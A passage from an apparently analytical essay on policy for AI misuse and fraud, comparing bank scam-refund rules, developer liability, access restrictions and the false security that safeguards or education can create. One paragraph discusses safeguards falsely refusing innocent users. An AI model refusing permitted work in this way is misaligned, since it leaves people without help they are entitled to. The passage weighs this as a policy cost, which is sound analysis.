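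Fraud policy gives the critics some support. In the Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026), the banks ask the government to keep encouraging consumers to take sensible steps. This is good advice, but the banks will pay less if customers bear more of the responsibility. Britain's caution test expects customers to pay attention to warnings from their bank, so an ignored warning can become a reason to refuse a refund, and almost every victim will have ignored one if the bank sends enough of them.

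In practice, British banks seldom refuse refunds for lack of caution, so Britain shows that a country can teach people to avoid fraud and still repay those who are defrauded. The critics' charge is fairest where a government offers courses instead of refunds or safeguards. It has least force against teaching people about scams that no developer can recognise, because withholding that education would only leave them less prepared.

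One objection to safeguards is that they also give power to a few companies. Anthropic, for example, decides which organisations may use its models with fewer restrictions on hacking and biology. A hospital or small security firm that it turns down may have no public authority to appeal to.

Liability could concentrate power further. If developers had to pay for all misuse, large companies could insure themselves or absorb the cost, while a small one might go out of business after a single case. Companies that release open-weight models would be especially exposed, because they can't stop misuse after a model is downloaded. The British refund scheme shows a mild version of this problem. Most payment firms coped easily, but the extra refunds cost one firm 2.6 per cent of its revenue. Capping liability, or protecting developers that meet a published standard, would reduce the danger but leave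 victims with more of the loss.

Safeguards also restrict people who have done nothing wrong, and even a low rate of false refusals affects many users. A narrow rule can limit this. The EU's ban on sexual images doesn't cover cartoons, medical uses or pictures whose subjects consented, and it doesn't stop developers from building models that can produce realistic images. An equally narrow rule for voices would be harder to write, because a cloned voice in a radio play may sound exactly like one in a fraud.

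Some critics also worry that safeguards create false security. A mother who has heard that AI companies now block voice cloning might trust a call she would otherwise have checked. Nobody has measured this effect directly, and the British refund data are only a distant comparison. Education can also create false security. The Swiss employees thought a training page meant that their IT department had stopped an attack. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing both what their safeguards block and what they miss, so that people know when they still need to call back.
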